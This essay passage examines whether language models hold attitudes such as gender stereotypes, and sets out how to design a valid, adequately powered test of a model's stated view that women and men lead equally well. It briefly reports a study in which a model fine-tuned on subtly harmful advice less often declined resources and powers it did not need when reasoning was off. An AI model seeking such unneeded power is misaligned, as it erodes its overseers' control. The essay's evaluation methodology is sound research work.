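Cook, Modig and colleagues, in *What Do LLMs Want?*, write that language models "don't actually want anything" because they are not sentient. They add that training gives models tendencies that resemble preferences, some of which developers did not intend. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) questions whether lacking consciousness means lacking wants. It argues that everyday practice gives some support for ascribing beliefs and desires to models, as long as those words carry no heavy metaphysical commitments, but recommends more caution about ascribing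 consciousness.

The dispute matters little to someone choosing software to screen applicants. Cook and colleagues accept that the tendencies exist. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is about meaning, so even if they are right, a trained reply may or may not predict a hiring decision. The dispute matters more for questions of blame and sincerity, and for whether anyone owes something to the model.

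### Is the stereotype the real attitude?

A model learns stereotyped associations from the text it was trained to predict, just as it learns other answers from fine-tuning. People who distrust the fine-tuned answers often assume that the associations are what the model really thinks and that fine-tuning only teaches it to hide them politely. But if an answer can't be evidence of a value because it was learned, the same objection applies to the associations.

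The association did come first, and there is some reason to think that models fall back on earlier patterns in situations that later training didn't cover. This is a reason to test unfamiliar situations, but an attitude isn't more genuine because it is older. Someone who grew up hearing that women can't lead, and changed their mind at university, doesn't secretly hold the childhood view just because they held it first. The case for treating the earlier attitude as the real one is even weaker for a base model. It can continue sexist and feminist documents equally well, so what it learned first was a range of other people's attitudes.

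Philosophers have had a similar argument about whether people's implicit biases are beliefs. Spaulding (2021) reports in *Beliefs and biases* that critics of the idea that they are beliefs say the biases are unstable, do not respond to evidence and guide action inconsistently. Defenders reply that the biases are stable enough, respond to some evidence and do guide action, if haphazardly. *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* proposes a stricter condition. A belief must be available for many kinds of inference, so that someone who holds it draws conclusions from it in unrelated settings. The essay accepts that implicit attitudes are more than bare associations but denies that they meet this condition.

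The stereotyped pairings of chat models also do badly by this standard. GPT-4's tendency to pair women with family words, for example, mostly disappeared when synonyms replaced the original words. The trained answer survives rewording much better, but it doesn't fully carry over into decisions either. On a dispositional account, whichever of the two explains more of a model's conduct has the better claim to be its attitude, and for GPT-4o that isn't obviously the stereotype. GPT-4o rated women's résumés higher, the opposite of what its word pairings would predict if they reflected its real opinion of women.

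## How should a test of a stated attitude be built?

GPT-4o's answers, word pairings and résumé scores came from separate studies that used different prompts, occupations and rules for counting replies. Some of the conflict between the results may therefore come from these differences rather than from the model. A fairer test would apply every method to the same model and the same kind of job, to check the single claim that the model regards women and men as equally fit to lead.

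### Defining the claim

Construct validity is how well a test score supports the conclusions people draw from it. A bathroom scale has good construct validity for measuring weight but very little for measuring health. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

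Official guidance on testing AI is mostly about ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring. But it leaves out propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and include tests of attitudes. An evaluator of ability may adjust a prompt until the model does its best, but adjusting a prompt until the model treats candidates fairly would no longer test whether it tends to treat them fairly.

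The first step is to specify the situations the claim covers. A usable claim might be: "When an English-speaking user asks the model to choose between a man and a woman with equally good records for a post managing other people, it picks the man between 45% and 55% of the time." To cover both prejudices in role congruity theory, the test also needs a second claim about how the model rates identical conduct by men and women. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such components separately.

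The researcher should also record the model's version, its standing instructions and whether it reasons before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, then tested whether the model would decline resources and powers it did not need. With reasoning on, the model declined them about as often as a copy trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off it declined them 30 percentage points less often. Nobody has shown the same effect for gender, but an employer may well turn reasoning off to save money, so the test should cover both settings.

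### Questions and word pairs

The researcher should pair each direct question with one that swaps women and men, and include the statement that women and men lead equally well. Some questions should describe the decisions the model will face later, such as "If two finalists for a hospital directorship had equal records, would you recommend the man?" The researcher then rewords every question several times, reverses the order of the options, and adds a version that allows "no difference" as an answer.

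Consistent answers to a test's questions would show that the test is reliable, but reliability is easier to achieve than validity. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 models 300 questions about habits such as refusing and adding disclaimers. Each model answered each question 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The five scales had reliabilities of at least 0.93 out of 1, but the models' scores correlated at only 0.09 on average with people's ratings of the models' behaviour. Direct questions and short scenarios about the same habit ranked the models in unrelated orders.

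Each word in the word pairings should have one obvious meaning and relate to leadership, not strength or family life. "Director" and "deputy" would work better than "head" and "chair", which also name a body part and a piece of furniture. Names such as Will and Grace have the same problem because they are also ordinary words. The prompt should allow "either" as an answer, and the names should swap places in half of the trials.

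### Decisions, unfamiliar tasks and the base model

The decision tasks belong in separate conversations. In the role-allocation task, the model assigns a man and a woman to two similar management posts, such as running the northern branch and the larger southern one. The researcher writes both career histories and then swaps the names, so that a stronger history helps each sex equally often. In the matched-candidate task, the model scores one applicant, and the researcher repeats the request in a new conversation with only the name and pronouns changed. The same design works for judgments of conduct, where the model rates a female director who overruled her committee and, in a new conversation, a male director who did the same.

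Because developers may have trained their models on name-swapped résumés, the test also needs less familiar tasks. For example, a user could paste in 40 messages from volunteers restoring a lighthouse and ask for a one-page plan for Monday. Ruth and Martin have both offered to run the site and have similar experience, and the plan has to say who can stop the work if the weather turns. The model then has to make a decision about leadership as part of writing the plan. Outsiders can't be certain the model hasn't seen such a task before, but keeping the prompts private reduces the risk that a later model trains on them. Outsiders can also check how artificial the prompts look. Kaplan did this by having two models rate how likely each prompt was to come from a test.

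A second model will probably have to score many of the replies, and it may miss the same things as the first. Contreras found that, for one trait (roughly, how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. People should therefore score a sample of the replies too. Wherever possible, the researcher should hide the candidate's sex from every scorer.

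If the developer has published the base model, the researcher should test that too, by having it continue a sentence such as "The board's choice for chief executive was" and comparing the probabilities of "Ruth" and "Martin" as the next word. The researcher repeats the comparison with a neutral sentence in case one name is more common. The chat model can continue the same sentences. If fine-tuning changed what the model says about women but left a lean toward "Martin" in place, that would be some evidence of a narrow response. Most of the leading commercial models have no public base version, so outsiders have to skip this step.

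### Do the methods measure the same attitude?

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a way to check whether a test measures a trait or only reflects the method of testing. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than two measures of different traits by the same method.

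The matrix below uses invented figures for attitudes to leaders' gender and age. Each correlation is calculated across many models, so 0.55 means that models whose answers favour men more also tend to choose men more often. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure's results are when it is repeated.

| Invented correlations | Gender, questions | Age, questions | Gender, decisions | Age, decisions |
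|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, questions | (0.90) | | | |
| Age, questions | 0.30 | (0.88) | | |
| Gender, decisions | 0.55 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Age, decisions | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.25 | (0.78) |

Here the two measures of gender attitudes correlate at 0.55 and the two measures of age attitudes at 0.50. This test passes because both figures are higher than the correlations between the two sets of questions (0.30) and between the two sets of decisions (0.25). Measurement error limits the correlation that two imperfect measures can reach. With reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, the limit is √(0.90 × 0.80), or about 0.85, so the 0.55 is out of a possible 0.85 rather than 1. If the two sets of questions had instead correlated at 0.75, and questions about gender at only 0.10 with decisions about gender, the questions would mostly be measuring a general habit of giving approved answers.

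Existing bias tests do badly by this standard. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Gender bias rankings agreed more with race bias rankings from the same benchmark than with gender bias rankings from a different one. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias test, was more closely related to results on reasoning tests than to results on other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, but a model could get this wrong through poor reasoning as easily as through prejudice. Desai and colleagues caution that low agreement can also mean that "bias" covers several different things, and that each benchmark may measure one of them well.

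A matrix like this needs many models that differ from each other. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.78, too wide to distinguish it reliably from 0.30. If every model firmly rejects the claim about men, there is also almost no variation in their answers to correlate with other measures. Researchers could create variation by fine-tuning copies of one model to favour men or women to different degrees.

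Such copies would also serve as a positive control, a case where the test should find an effect. Kaplan combined a positive control with a null test, which compared two sets of answers from the same model and correctly found almost no difference. A good null test for gender would put the names Ruth and Helen on matched résumés. If their scores differ as much as Ruth's and Martin's, the model may be reacting to particular names rather than to sex.

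### How many prompts does the test need?

Suppose a fair model would pick the man 50% of the time, and the researcher wants to detect a rate of 55%. Two conventional settings determine the size of the test. At the 5% level, it would wrongly report a lean in 5% of experiments on a fair model. With 80% power, it would detect the lean to 55% in 80% of experiments. The number of independent choices required is

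n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is 0.50 and p₁ is 0.55. This gives about 783.

Prompts from one template are not independent, however. If the lighthouse plan favours Martin for some incidental reason, 30 versions of it with different surnames will probably all favour him. The design effect shows how many times more prompts this makes necessary:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

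Here m is the number of prompts per template. The correlation ρ is 0 if choices on prompts from the same template are no more alike than choices on prompts from different templates, and 1 if prompts from the same template always produce the same choice. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. With 30 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the researcher needs about 5,300 prompts instead of 783.

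| Prompts per template | Design effect | Templates needed | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 783 | 783 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 282 | 1,410 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 220 | 2,200 |
| 30 | 6.8 | 178 | 5,340 |

Adding prompts to a template soon stops helping, because one template can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent prompts. That limit is five in this example, so the researcher needs at least 157 templates. Writing 282 templates and using each five times would take more work than writing 178, but would cut the total number of prompts by almost three quarters.

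The value of 0.2 is only an assumption, and a researcher should estimate the correlation in a pilot. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), models answered 120 prompts 20 times each. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. Across nine comparisons in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the median design effect was 1.88, but the largest was 31.5. Repeating an identical prompt can add even less information than varying a template. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated ratings of one item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

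The significance test has to allow for templates too. Helm and Priebe propose a test that can use a single number per template, here the share of choices for the man minus the share for the woman. Software flips the sign of each number at random, thousands of times, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the real one. With five templates there are only 32 combinations of signs, and two of them always give an average as far from zero as the real one. The p-value therefore can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, so the result can't be significant at the 5% level even if the model picks the man every time.

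Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against turning off a model's randomness to reduce noise, because doing so can change the result. If a model choosing between two names picks Martin 55% of the time in normal use, it would pick Martin 100% of the time with randomness off, because it would always take the more likely name.

### Effect sizes and refusals

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the model had no real lean. It depends on the number of prompts as well as the size of the lean. With about 78,500 independent choices, a test would usually detect a model that picks the man 50.5% of the time, a lean so small that few employers would care about it. With 100 choices, a model that picked him 55 times would not give a significant result, although its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 65%. The report should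 therefore give the estimated rate and its confidence interval first.

To support a claim of equal treatment, the researcher can check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the range chosen at the start, here 45% to 55%. A non-significant result isn't enough. If the model is exactly fair, the check needs about 860 independent choices to have an 80% chance of passing. The researcher should also publish the results for each template and each type of job, because an average can hide opposite biases.

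*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, an announcement from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the larger set of similar questions. A disposition concerns the larger set, so the confidence interval for an estimate of it has to account for which templates the researcher happened to write. This interval will usually be wider than one that covers only the questions in the test.

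Researchers should count refusals separately from answers of "either" and from replies that nobody could score. Suppose that in 1,000 prompts a model picks the man 60 times and the woman 40 times, answers "either" 850 times, and refuses 50 times. It favours men 60 to 40 when it chooses, but the difference across all prompts is only 2 percentage points. If every refusal had been a choice of the man, the difference would be 7 points in favour of men; if every one had been a choice of the woman, it would be 3 points in favour of women. Publishing both limits lets readers judge how much the refusals matter. Researchers should also check whether the refusal rate depends on which sex has the stronger record, because that would be a difference in treatment too.

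Researchers should write down all these decisions before sending the first prompt, including the number of templates, the range that counts as equal and how they will treat refusals. Otherwise, with several methods and two reasoning settings, they could easily find a combination that supports the conclusion they expected. Kaplan chose the main comparison and analysis before each experiment and labelled later analyses as exploratory.

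### Interpreting the results

The plan should also state which results would support each hypothesis. It should give the most weight to unfamiliar tasks and the least to word pairings. In the table, "equal" means that, for every type of job, the confidence interval lies inside the range set in advance.

| Answers to questions | Familiar decisions | Unfamiliar tasks | Hypothesis supported |
|---|---|---|---|
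| Reject both mirrored claims in every wording | Equal | Equal | General disposition to treat men and women alike, even if word pairings follow the stereotype |
| Reject both claims | Equal | Lean towards men | Narrow response that also covers familiar decisions |
| Reject both claims | Lean towards men | Lean towards men | Narrow response limited to direct questions |
| Reject both claims | Lean towards women | Lean towards women | Narrow response, alongside a steady preference for women that the answers do not reveal |
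| Reject both claims | Depend on name order or other details | Depend on similar details | Narrow response to questions, with no stable attitude behind the decisions |
| Change with wording or option order | Depend on name order or other details | Depend on similar details | No stable attitude |
| Favour one sex | Favour the same sex | Favour the same sex | General disposition, but to favour that sex |
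| Mostly refusals | Mostly refusals | Mostly refusals | None of the three |
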